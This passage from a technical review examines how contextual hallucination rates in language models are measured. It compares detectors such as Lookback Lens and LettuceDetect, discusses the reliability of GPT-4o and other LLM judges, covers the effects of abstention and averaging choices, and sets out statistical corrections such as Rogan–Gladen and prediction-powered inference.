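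LettuceDetect's totals are much closer to the annotators', but it overcounts hallucinations in question answering and undercounts them in summarisation. Suppose annotators find 20 hallucinated responses in every 100 on both tasks. With the precision and recall in the table, LettuceDetect would flag about 23 answers and 17 summaries, so the model would appear to hallucinate more when answering questions. Researchers can correct a rate for such errors only if they have measured the checker's accuracy on the same task.

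LettuceDetect is also worse at locating errors in summaries than in answers. It marked 62% of the hallucinated text in answers but 35% in summaries, with similar precision on both.

### The Lookback Lens study

Chuang and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by training a detector on one task and trying it on the other. They used 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, and later tried the detector on XSum. Each question came with three documents, and the one containing the answer was between two irrelevant ones. They kept the number of documents small to study hallucination rather than the difficulty of using a long context.

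Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, wrote the responses. GPT-4o then judged each one and listed any wrong phrases. It judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be free of errors. Chuang and colleagues did not use HaluEval, which contains deliberately corrupted responses, because a detector might learn to recognise who wrote a text instead of whether it contained an error. In their own data, the same model wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated text.

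The detector, called Lookback Lens, is based on the idea that a model may attend less to the context, and more to its own earlier words, when it writes something unsupported. Models of this type contain many attention heads, and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the preceding tokens. For one head at one step, let *A*<sub>context</sub> be the average weight on each context token and *A*<sub>new</sub> the average weight on each token that the model has already written. The lookback ratio is

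*LR* = *A*<sub>context</sub> / (*A*<sub>context</sub> + *A*<sub>new</sub>).

Suppose the context has 100 tokens, the model has written 10, and an attention head puts 0.8 of its weight on the context and 0.2 on the written tokens. The average weights per token are 0.8/100 = 0.008 and 0.2/10 = 0.02, so the ratio is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.02), or 0.29. If the head instead splits its weight equally between the context and the written tokens, the averages are 0.005 and 0.05, and the ratio drops to 0.09.

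Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 ratios for every token. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the 1,024 averages into a logistic regression, which turns their weighted sum into a probability.

For some heads, a lower ratio, meaning relatively less attention to the context, was the better sign of faithful text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads help keep a response consistent with itself. Detectors restricted to 100 heads of only one type transferred less well than a detector that used the 100 most influential heads across both types.

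The ratio also depends on the lengths of the context and the output. If the head in the example still puts 0.8 of its weight on the context after 50 tokens, its ratio is 0.67, although its division of attention has not changed. With 1,000 context tokens instead of 100, the ratio after 10 tokens would be 0.04. News articles and sets of passages differ in length, as do summaries and answers, so a ratio that is normal in one task may be unusual in the other.

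### Transfer on marked spans and on sliding windows

Chuang and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucinated stretch of text as more suspect than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100.

They divided the responses in two ways. For the test on marked spans, the hallucinated examples were the phrases that GPT-4o had listed. The faithful examples were the text before the first such phrase, the text after the last one, and whole responses without errors. For the test on sliding windows, they moved an eight-token window along each response and counted the window as hallucinated if it overlapped a listed phrase. The table compares Lookback Lens with a similar classifier that used hidden states from layer 28 of the same model. The classifiers were trained on the task before each arrow.

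| Detector and unit | Questions → questions | Questions → summaries | Summaries → summaries | Summaries → questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, marked spans | 91.2 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Hidden states, marked spans | 91.4 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Lookback Lens, windows | 87.1 | 66.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, windows | 97.3 | 57.7 | 95.2 | 58.8 |

Both detectors transferred well on marked spans. But in practice nobody marks spans in advance, so the windows are the more realistic test. With windows, Lookback Lens fell to about 66 on the other task, and the hidden-state classifier fell almost to chance despite near-perfect scores on its own task.

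The marked spans may also have been easier to classify because of their position. Many of the faithful spans began at the first word of a response or covered all of it, while hallucinated ones could appear anywhere. Because the ratio changes with position, a detector could gain some of its score from a span's position rather than its faithfulness.

An entailment model also performed differently on the two tasks. Chuang and colleagues used one from Vectara that had been trained on about 731,000 examples. It scored 76.6 for summaries and 58.6 for answers on marked spans, but 57.1 and 61.8 on eight-token windows. The windows are a poor test of entailment models, which normally receive complete sentences.

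### Using the detector to reduce hallucinations on XSum

Chuang and colleagues next used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model repeatedly produced eight continuations of eight tokens each, and they kept the one the detector rated least likely to be hallucinated. For this experiment, they trained the detector only on CNN/DailyMail.

GPT-4o judged 510 of 1,000 XSum summaries to be hallucinated without guidance and 414 with it. That is a drop of 9.6 percentage points, or 18.8% of the original 510. Guidance from the Vectara model worked about as well, leaving 410 hallucinated summaries, while the hidden-state classifiers gave no improvement.

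On Natural Questions, guidance raised the share of responses that contain a listed answer from 71.2% to 74.2%. This improvement cannot be compared with the one on XSum, because the Natural Questions score measures whether the answer is correct and the XSum score measures whether the article supports the summary.

The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat gained less. When Chuang and colleagues applied the 7B model's detector to it without retraining, the share of hallucinated XSum summaries fell by 3.2 percentage points. Guidance from the detector cannot help if all eight continuations contain an error.

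### How reliable were GPT-4o's labels?

These results depend on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o's instructions followed the strict rule, but the prompt also included the reference summary or, for question answering, the list of accepted answers.

This is a particular problem on XSum, where most references contain something that the article does not support. If the reference gives an election year that is missing from the article, the judge may accept the same year in the model's summary. In question answering, it may accept an answer because it is on the list, without checking that the documents support it. The instructions told GPT-4o to rely only on the document and warned that a response could differ from the reference and still be true, but they did not warn that the reference itself could be unsupported.

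Chuang and colleagues had people check some of GPT-4o's labels. Three people reviewed each of 70 XSum summaries, and a majority agreed with the label on 68 of them, or 97.1%. For Natural Questions, a majority agreed on 47 of 50 answers, or 94%. But the reviewers saw GPT-4o's label first and only had to say whether it was right. That may have inclined them to agree, especially if finding an error meant rereading a whole article.

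Even if the reviewers had judged independently, the small samples would make the results imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 90% to 99% for summaries and 84% to 98% for answers. The reviewed summaries also came from XSum, whereas the detector learned from labels on CNN/DailyMail. Because reviewers gave a single yes or no on each judgement, the check does not separately measure how accurately GPT-4o marked the phrases used for training.

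In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with a human expert's on 75 samples. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7. If about half the samples were hallucinated, the two would have agreed on roughly 85% of them, well below 97%.

Matys and colleagues also repeated the labelling with new responses from the same Llama model, again using GPT-4o as the judge. The share of responses judged truthful changed so much that the order of the tasks reversed:

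| Study | Natural Questions | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 67.8% | 49.6% | 49.0% |
| Matys and colleagues | 54.9% | 74.4% | 63.2% |

In the first study, the model hallucinated more in summaries than in answers, and in the second it hallucinated more in answers. The differences, of up to 25 percentage points, are far too large to be sampling error. Both studies used the same model and judge, so the cause must lie in details such as the prompts and the selection of examples. Matys and colleagues, for instance, used only 1,535 of the questions and excluded inputs longer than 4,096 tokens.

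The XSum result is also uncertain because GPT-4o both labelled the detector's training data and judged the summaries that the detector had helped to choose. Some of the 96 summaries may therefore have improved only by GPT-4o's standards. A fall that large in 1,000 summaries is unlikely to be chance, but hand labels would give a better estimate of its size.

### Repeating the transfer test

Two later studies retested Lookback Lens. Matys and colleagues retrained it on their new responses. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, kept the original responses and labels but scored single tokens instead of windows. The table gives the AUROC for each direction of transfer.

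| Study | Unit | Natural Questions → CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Eight-token windows | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Matys and colleagues | Eight-token windows | 68.1 | 52.1 |
| Frasca and colleagues | Single tokens | 68.6 | 62.0 |

The three studies agree on transfer from questions to summaries, but in the other direction their results range from modest to hardly better than guessing. The classifiers released by Chuang and colleagues also did hardly better than guessing when Matys and colleagues tested them, scoring 50.6 on Natural Questions. One possible reason is that Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions, so new wording can change its ratios. A detector that Matys and colleagues built from attention to the supplied passage alone scored 66.0 on Natural Questions after training on summaries.

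Frasca and colleagues also made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test data, which the original split had not guaranteed. Lookback Lens then scored only 72 on Natural Questions and 74 on CNN/DailyMail when trained and tested on the same task. The original figures of 85 to 87 may have been too high, perhaps because overlapping windows from one response appeared in both sets. If those figures were too high, the original study also overstated how much the detector's score falls when it changes task, because it measured the fall from them.

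Later internal detectors have not solved the problem. Frasca and colleagues' detector, which treats tokens as a network linked by attention, scored about 75 on either task but only 64 to 66 when transferred from one to the other. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a second model read each source and response. Their detector's F1, which combines precision and recall, was 97 to 99 out of 100 on news summaries in which a version of GPT-4.1 had planted errors, but fell to 75 on stories with logical contradictions, where Lookback Lens scored 48.

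*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows how a detector can score well by distinguishing between tasks rather than detecting hallucinations. On Llama-2-7B's responses in RAGTruth, the internal detector ReDeEP had an overall AUROC of 73.2. Within single tasks, it scored 63.6 on questions, 57.7 on summaries and 39.5 on descriptions of businesses. Annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the business descriptions and in about half of the other responses, so a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 71.2.

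Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple classifier of hidden states on RAGTruth's questions and tested it on the summaries, and also did the reverse. It scored about 53 in both directions. A score pooled across both tasks can hide such a failure, so researchers need to report detector results separately for each task.

### SHAM-Bench's results on six tasks

Huang and Lane compared checkers that need only the texts. Their benchmark combines test sets from six hand-labelled datasets into 6,461 examples of six tasks. In two of the tasks, answering questions without a passage and writing biographies, the original models had no context, so Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve passages afterwards for the checkers to compare the responses with. The results on these two tasks measure how well a checker works on unfamiliar material, but the errors are not contextual hallucinations.

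The table gives the F1 for hallucinated words, out of 100. The four trained detectors are LettuceDetect; a Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on RAGTruth; FAVA, which was trained on Wikipedia passages with inserted errors; and PsiloQA, which was trained on answers labelled by GPT-4o. GPT-5-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, is a prompted judge that reasons before it lists the wrong phrases.

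| Task | PsiloQA | LettuceDetect | Llama 2 tuned on RAGTruth | FAVA | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a passage | 7.2 | 83.3 | 86.5 | 69.6 | 60.3 |
| Summaries | 35.9 | 54.1 | 46.9 | 37.6 | 49.5 |
| Business records | 8.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 24.3 | 52.8 |
| Questions without a passage | 33.8 | 32.4 | 36.7 | 31.9 | 40.2 |
| Biographies | 36.3 | 19.8 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 52.5 |
| Translation | 21.6 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 43.5 |
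| Mean of the six tasks | 23.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 38.1 | 49.8 |

The tuned Llama 2 has the highest mean, but it has an advantage because all the questions with a passage, all the business records and a quarter of the summaries come from RAGTruth. On the three tasks with no RAGTruth material, the mean is 37 for the tuned Llama 2, 30 for LettuceDetect and 45 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also varies least across the six tasks, with a standard deviation of 7 points, against 19 for the tuned Llama 2 and 21 for LettuceDetect.

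Changing the dataset can lower a detector's score as much as changing the task. The tuned Llama 2 scored 83.5 on RAGTruth's summaries, 32.3 on FaithBench's and 35.7 on the XSum summaries from 2020. GPT-5-mini scored 54.1, 38.7 and 51.4 on the same three sets. A detector that works on one collection of news summaries may therefore need testing again on another.

Entailment models give one verdict per sentence, so Huang and Lane scored them separately, at the sentence level. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored 73.0 on summaries and 46.6 on answers, and AlignScore scored 62.6 and 49.2. Both models may have scored lower on answers because answers often contain sentences such as "Based on the provided passages, here are the steps", which make no claim about the subject and do not follow from any part of the source.

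### Credit for responses without errors

Huang and Lane's scores for questions with a passage look surprisingly high. They report an F1 of 83.3 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's answers and 69.5 on its summaries, while Kovács and Recski measured 64.4 and 44.6 for the same detector and test set.

Different averaging methods probably explain most of the difference. Kovács and Recski counted overlapping characters across the whole test set, while Huang and Lane appear to have calculated F1 for each response and then averaged the results. Under the second method, a response without errors seems to score 100 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. If 80 of 100 responses had no errors, a detector that never flagged anything would score 80. On the business records, where responses without errors are much rarer, the two studies' scores are close, at 60.0 and 61.4.

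This also casts doubt on FAVA's scores of 69.6 for answers and 76.1 for RAGTruth's summaries. Huang and Lane suggest that FAVA did well on these tasks because they resemble its training material. But a detector that seldom flags anything would also score well on them and badly on the XSum summaries, where 91% of responses contain a hallucination and FAVA scored 22.8.

### Detectors that repeat the error rate of their training data

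In most of RAGTruth's training summaries, few or none of the words are hallucinated. Huang and Lane found that the Llama 2 model tuned on them also marked few words as hallucinated in other datasets, including those with many more errors. By contrast, about 96% of the PsiloQA model's training examples contained a hallucination, and it flagged far too much text in RAGTruth. Its F1 was 54.7 on the XSum summaries but only 5.3 on RAGTruth's.

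This is worse than random error when measuring a hallucination rate, because a detector trained on mostly faithful text will tend to give a low rate for any model, and one trained on mostly hallucinated text a high rate. Part of the difference between two published rates may therefore come from the detectors' training data.

A prompted judge has no such training set, but its performance still depends on its settings. Letting GPT-5-mini reason before answering raised its mean F1 from 42.5 to 49.8. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved from 29.8 to 44.2, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its average score on responses without errors rose from 13 to 67. Automatically tuning the prompt on five examples per task improved results on summaries and on questions with a passage but worsened them on questions without one.

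### Missed errors and mistaken labels

GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped 74.9% of the spans that annotators had marked (7,542 of 10,066). An F1 near 50 therefore reflects many disagreements about where an error starts and ends. In one FaithBench passage, about 55% of the University of Mississippi's undergraduates, and 60% of its students overall, come from Mississippi. A model's summary described the student body as "55% undergraduate". GPT-5-mini marked all the words that the annotators had marked, plus twice as many others, so its F1 for that response was only 50, though it was 100 when scored by sentence.

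Huang and Lane then examined the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. They attributed 64% to errors in the human labels, 14% to overgeneralisation in the response, 11% to unsupported details, 7% to facts attached to the wrong source or subject, and 3% to subjective language. If the 64% figure is right, about 16% of all the human-marked spans are questionable.

However, GPT-5.4 did the classification, and nobody checked the results by hand. GPT-5.4 belongs to the same model family as GPT-5-mini and may miss the same errors. The category for label errors was also broad, since it included duplicate spans, fragments and acceptable inferences. Some labels in that category may follow a stricter rule than GPT-5.4 would apply.

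The analysis also covered only the spans that GPT-5-mini missed, so it did not measure how many of the judge's apparent false alarms were real errors that annotators had overlooked, as had happened in RAGTruth. To settle both questions, people would need to relabel a random sample from each task without seeing the original labels or the judge's verdicts.

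## Turning labels into a rate

A rate is one count divided by another, and researchers can choose what to count for each. These choices can change the rate tenfold even when the labels stay the same. Abstentions and the judge's mistakes also affect it, as does chance when the sample is small.

### Five measures of the same errors

Suppose annotators have labelled five responses, each written from a supplied text. The table shows how much of each response they marked as hallucinated:

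| Response | Sentences | Atomic claims | Words | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 15 | 1 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 45 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 50 | 1 |
| E | 2 of 8 | 3 of 21 | 8 of 130 | 3 |
| Total | 4 of 16 | 5 of 40 | 15 of 250 | 5 |

These labels give five different results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
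| Rate by response | responses with at least one hallucination ÷ all responses = 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| Rate by sentence | hallucinated sentences ÷ all sentences = 4 ÷ 16 | 25% |
| Rate by claim | hallucinated claims ÷ all claims = 5 ÷ 40 | 12.5% |
| Rate by word | hallucinated words ÷ all words = 15 ÷ 250 | 6% |
| Hallucination density | 100 × spans ÷ words = 100 × 5 ÷ 250 | 2.0 per hundred words |

The method of averaging also affects the rate. Pooling all 16 sentences gives 25%. Calculating each response's share and then averaging the five gives 32%, because response B's single wrong sentence then counts as much as all eight sentences of response E.

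Some comparisons between models depend on the measure. In RAGTruth, annotators found hallucinations in 510 of Llama-2-7B's 989 answers to questions (52%) and 378 of Mistral 7B's (38%). Yet Niu and colleagues report the same density for both models, 0.59 hallucinated spans per hundred words. The span counts imply that Llama's answers were longer, averaging about 170 words against about 100 for Mistral's. On the business records, GPT-4 had slightly fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5-Turbo but a higher density (0.27 against 0.18), because its descriptions were shorter.

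The rate by response is more useful to someone who will pass a response on without checking it, since one error is enough to mislead the recipient. Density is fairer to models that write long responses, but a model can lower it by padding a response with safe sentences.

### How length raises the rate by response

If each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors in different sentences are independent, the rate for responses of *m* sentences is

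*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *p* at 0.05, the rate is 5% for one sentence and, as before, 14% for three and 34% for eight. Solving for *p* turns a rate by response back into a rate by sentence:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *R*)<sup>1/*m*</sup>.

Measuring hallucination per sentence instead of per response can reverse a comparison. A model that hallucinates in 30% of its six-sentence summaries and 20% of its two-sentence answers seems worse at summarising. But if every sentence within a task has the same independent chance of containing a hallucination, the per-sentence rates are 5.8% for summaries and 10.6% for answers.

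The conversion is accurate only if hallucinated spans occur independently, and RAGTruth's counts show that this assumption fails differently on the two tasks. Llama-2-7B's 989 answers contain 1,010 spans. If the spans had fallen at random, about 64% of the answers would have had at least one, but only 52% did. Its 943 summaries contain 517 spans. Random placement would have put at least one in about 42% of the summaries, but 46% had one. A hallucinated answer had 2.0 spans on average and a hallucinated summary 1.2. Errors were therefore more clustered than chance would predict in answers and more spread out in summaries, though differences in response length and in how annotators divided the spans may explain some of this.

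Bunching can greatly lower the rate by response. If one response in ten has errors in half of its eight sentences and the other nine have no errors, the rate by sentence is still 5%, but the rate by response is 10% instead of 34%.

Hallucinations also become more likely towards the end of a response. Niu and colleagues found this in both answers and news summaries, and Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured the same tendency in longer summaries. They divided each summary into small claims, used an entailment model to score how well the source supported each one, and averaged the scores within each fifth of the summary. For Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Mistral-7B's scores, however, were often lowest near the start.

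The decline does not seem inherent in summaries. Scores for the human-written references for long CNN/DailyMail summaries dipped in the middle and recovered by the end. When Yang and colleagues had Llama summarise a text in pieces and merge the results, its score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

If errors become more likely as a response goes on, it is unsafe to predict the error rate of long responses from short ones. Suppose the probabilities of an error in eight successive sentences are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9%. Then 7.8% of three-sentence responses contain an error, from which the formula predicts 19% for eight sentences, but the true figure is 34%. Researchers who want to compare responses of different lengths would do better to ask the models for a fixed length than to adjust the rates afterwards.

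### What abstentions do to the denominator

A response that declines to answer usually contains no hallucination, so someone has to decide whether it belongs in the denominator. Take 100 questions, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. A model hallucinates on 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, which makes 15 hallucinations if it answers everything. The table shows what happens if it declines 20 questions:

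| Behaviour | Answered | Hallucinated | Share of answered questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| Declines 20 at random | 80 | 12 | 15% | 12% |
| Declines 20 hard ones | 80 | 9 | 11% | 9% |

A model can lower its hallucination rate over all questions by declining at random. Dividing by the number of answered questions removes this advantage, but a model can still improve its score by declining hard questions. Users may want that behaviour, but the model is then scored on an easier set of questions than a model that answered everything.

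*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their error rates over all questions, including unanswered ones, are 0.05% and 8%. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so the first may look far safer only because it answers so few.

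They therefore report two numbers, coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), and compare methods at the same coverage. If a model's risk is *r*<sub>0</sub> when it answers everything, *c* is its coverage when it may decline, and *g* is the share of declined questions that it would have got wrong, then its new risk is

*r* = [*r*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − *c*)*g*] / *c*,

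as long as its other answers stay the same. In the table, *g* is 15% for the random refusals and 30% for the refusals of hard questions.

Comparing methods at the same coverage changed the explanation for TruthRL's success. This training method rewards a model for correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with abstentions scored in between. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the original model, withholding enough of that model's least confident answers to match coverage. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model had got wrong about 84% of the questions TruthRL declined and about 85% of those withheld using the best confidence measure. TruthRL still had lower risk on average, but mainly because training had improved its answers, rather than its choice of which questions to decline. The questions came without passages, so the errors were not contextual hallucinations,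 but risk and coverage are calculated the same way.

Two models' hallucination rates can differ only because one declines more questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another closed-book test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of subjects acceptably. Their hallucination rates across all questions were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. The gap was much smaller among the questions they answered, where the rates were 44% and 60%.

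Joren and colleagues supplied models with passages and withheld doubtful answers, which reduced hallucinations by 2–10% among the questions the models still answered. Such gains are easier to interpret when the publisher also reports coverage, as Vectara does with the answer rate on its leaderboard.

Other exclusions also change the denominator. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts only 5,767 of RAGTruth's 5,934 answers to questions, so it reports a rate of 29.6%, while Niu and colleagues report 29.1%.

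### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

When a program supplies the labels, the measured rate is the share of responses it flags. Multiplying the number of flagged responses by precision gives the number of correct flags, and so does multiplying the number of hallucinated responses by recall. It follows that

measured rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision.

Niu and colleagues tested several checkers on 150 inputs from each task, with six responses to each. SelfCheckGPT compares a response with three others from the same model, and the last checker is the Llama 2 model that they fine-tuned on RAGTruth. The "factor" is recall divided by precision:

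| Checker | Questions: precision, recall | Factor | Summaries: precision, recall | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 18.8%, 84.4% | 4.5 | 23.4%, 89.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 33.2%, 90.6% | 2.7 | 31.5%, 97.6% | 3.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.0%, 58.0% | 1.7 | 31.1%, 56.5% | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 61.6%, 76.3% | 1.24 | 64.0%, 54.9% | 0.86 |

GPT-4-turbo overstated the rate about threefold on both tasks. (Its published F1 for questions, 45.6, does not match its published precision and recall, which give 48.6. If the precision is the misprint, the factor for questions is about 3.0.) The fine-tuned model came much closer, overstating the rate by 24% on questions and understating it by 14% on summaries. LettuceDetect erred in the same direction on each task.

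Newer judges can be just as far off as these older checkers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares seven judges with human labels on 900 answers from three small models. People labelled each answer for factual correctness. When prompted to check instead whether a short reference answer supported the response, GPT-5.4 overestimated hallucination rates by 36 to 48 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.7 by 3 to 7 points. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that people had passed. Its error fell below 8 points on all three models when it was prompted to judge factual correctness.

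Faithfulness to the context is the right standard for grounded generation, so those figures do not measure how badly GPT-5.4 would do with a full passage. But they show that a prompt's wording can shift a rate by tens of points, even with a strong judge. A rate can also be accurate when individual labels are wrong. With the factual prompt, Claude's rate for Llama-3-8B was within half a point of the human rate, but only because 17 false alarms nearly cancelled 18 misses.

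The same arithmetic applies to human screening. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a deployed financial chatbot for which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as containing any kind of error. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 51.6% as hallucinations. Extrapolating to all 960 gives a hallucination rate of 21.9% across the 2,265 responses. This calculation multiplies the flagged share by precision but does not divide by recall, so it assumes that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations. If the assessors had caught only 80% of the hallucinations, the true rate would be 27%.

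### Why the factor does not carry over to a better model

Precision depends on how often the tested model hallucinates, so the factor measured for one model can be wrong for another. Two other quantities are more stable. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of faithful responses that the judge passes. If *θ* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the measured rate is

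*q* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *θ*).

For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, this gives:

| True rate | Measured rate | Factor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 10.8 | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 2.8 | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 1.8 | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 1.1 | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 90% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but when hallucinations are rare, its false alarms on faithful responses outnumber the hallucinations it catches. A model that hallucinates 1% of the time would seem only slightly better than one that does so 5% of the time. A judge that was good enough for the models of 2023 may therefore be too error-prone for better ones.

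### Correcting the rate with a small sample of human labels

Solving the same equation for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

*θ* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

If the measured rate is 14% and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%.

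Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this to language models used as judges. People and the judge both label a calibration set, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judge must do better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also notes, because otherwise the correction's denominator is zero or negative. The correction also assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the responses being tested.

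When the hallucination rate is low, small errors in those estimates can change the corrected rate substantially. In the example, the corrected rate would be 2.6% if the specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.90, and 7.3% if it were 0.92. Even 200 faithful responses are only enough to estimate the specificity to within about 4 percentage points.

A second method, prediction-powered inference, skips sensitivity and specificity and corrects the judge's average error directly. Suppose the judge flags 14% of a large set. In a random sample of 200 other responses, it flags 28 and people find 10 hallucinated. The judge is 9 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 14% − 9%, or 5%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate on the sample and adds a weighted adjustment:

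*θ* = human rate on sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on large set − judge's rate on sample).

The weight *λ* is larger when the judge's labels are more informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these 95% margins of error for a true rate of 5%, with 1,000 responses labelled only by the judge, 200 labelled by both, and the same sensitivity and specificity of 0.9:

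| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels on the 200 alone | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.7 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone, and the third is only slightly more precise. Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction does better than using the same human labels alone. If the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and unlimited responses to label, the correction does better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be about 0.96. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

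Results from a working product are consistent with this. In *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems*, Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that answers an investment fund's questions from company documents. They collected 20 responses to each of 121 questions, then had people label a sample of the sentences and GPT-4o label all of them. People found hallucinations in 12–20% of sentences, depending on the subject. PPI++ gave nearly the same estimates and margins as the human labels alone, because GPT-4o's agreement with people was sometimes close to chance.

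The Rogan–Gladen correction works better when the calibration set has a different hallucination rate from the test set. Suppose half of the calibration responses are hallucinated. The judge with 0.9 sensitivity and specificity flags exactly half of them, so its average error there is zero, and prediction-powered inference leaves the 14% estimate uncorrected. Rogan–Gladen still gives 5%. But neither method is reliable with a calibration set like FaithBench, which over-represents summaries that automatic detectors disagree about, because a judge will probably make more mistakes on those than on ordinary summaries.

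The judge's accuracy can also differ between the models it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large, as the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used one calibration set for both models made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. PPI++ with separate calibration sets correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

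The mistake grew because the correction divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends publishing this quantity for each model, with its confidence interval, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. For the same reason, each task needs its own human-labelled sample.

### Sampling error

Even perfect labels leave uncertainty about which articles or questions happened to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For a rate *R* measured on *n* independent responses, it is

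*SE* = √[*R*(1 − *R*) / *n*],

and the 95% confidence interval is *R* ± 1.96 × *SE*. A rate of 5% has a margin of 4.3 points with 100 responses and 1.4 points with 1,000.

This formula works badly for low rates in small samples. If a model makes no errors in 100 responses, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model could never hallucinate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for samples below a few hundred. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7% for no errors in 100 responses, and from 2.2% to 11.2% for five errors.

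Responses that share a source are not independent. RAGTruth has 17,790 responses but only 2,965 inputs, and all six models may make errors on the same difficult article. Miller shows how to account for this clustering. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence.

Sentence-level rates have the same problem. For 100 summaries of eight sentences each and a sentence rate of 5%, treating all 800 sentences as independent gives a margin of 1.5 points. If the sentences in each summary were always all correct or all wrong, the margin would be 4.3 points, the same as for 100 independent sentences. This kind of mistake may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models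 are 40–60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same items

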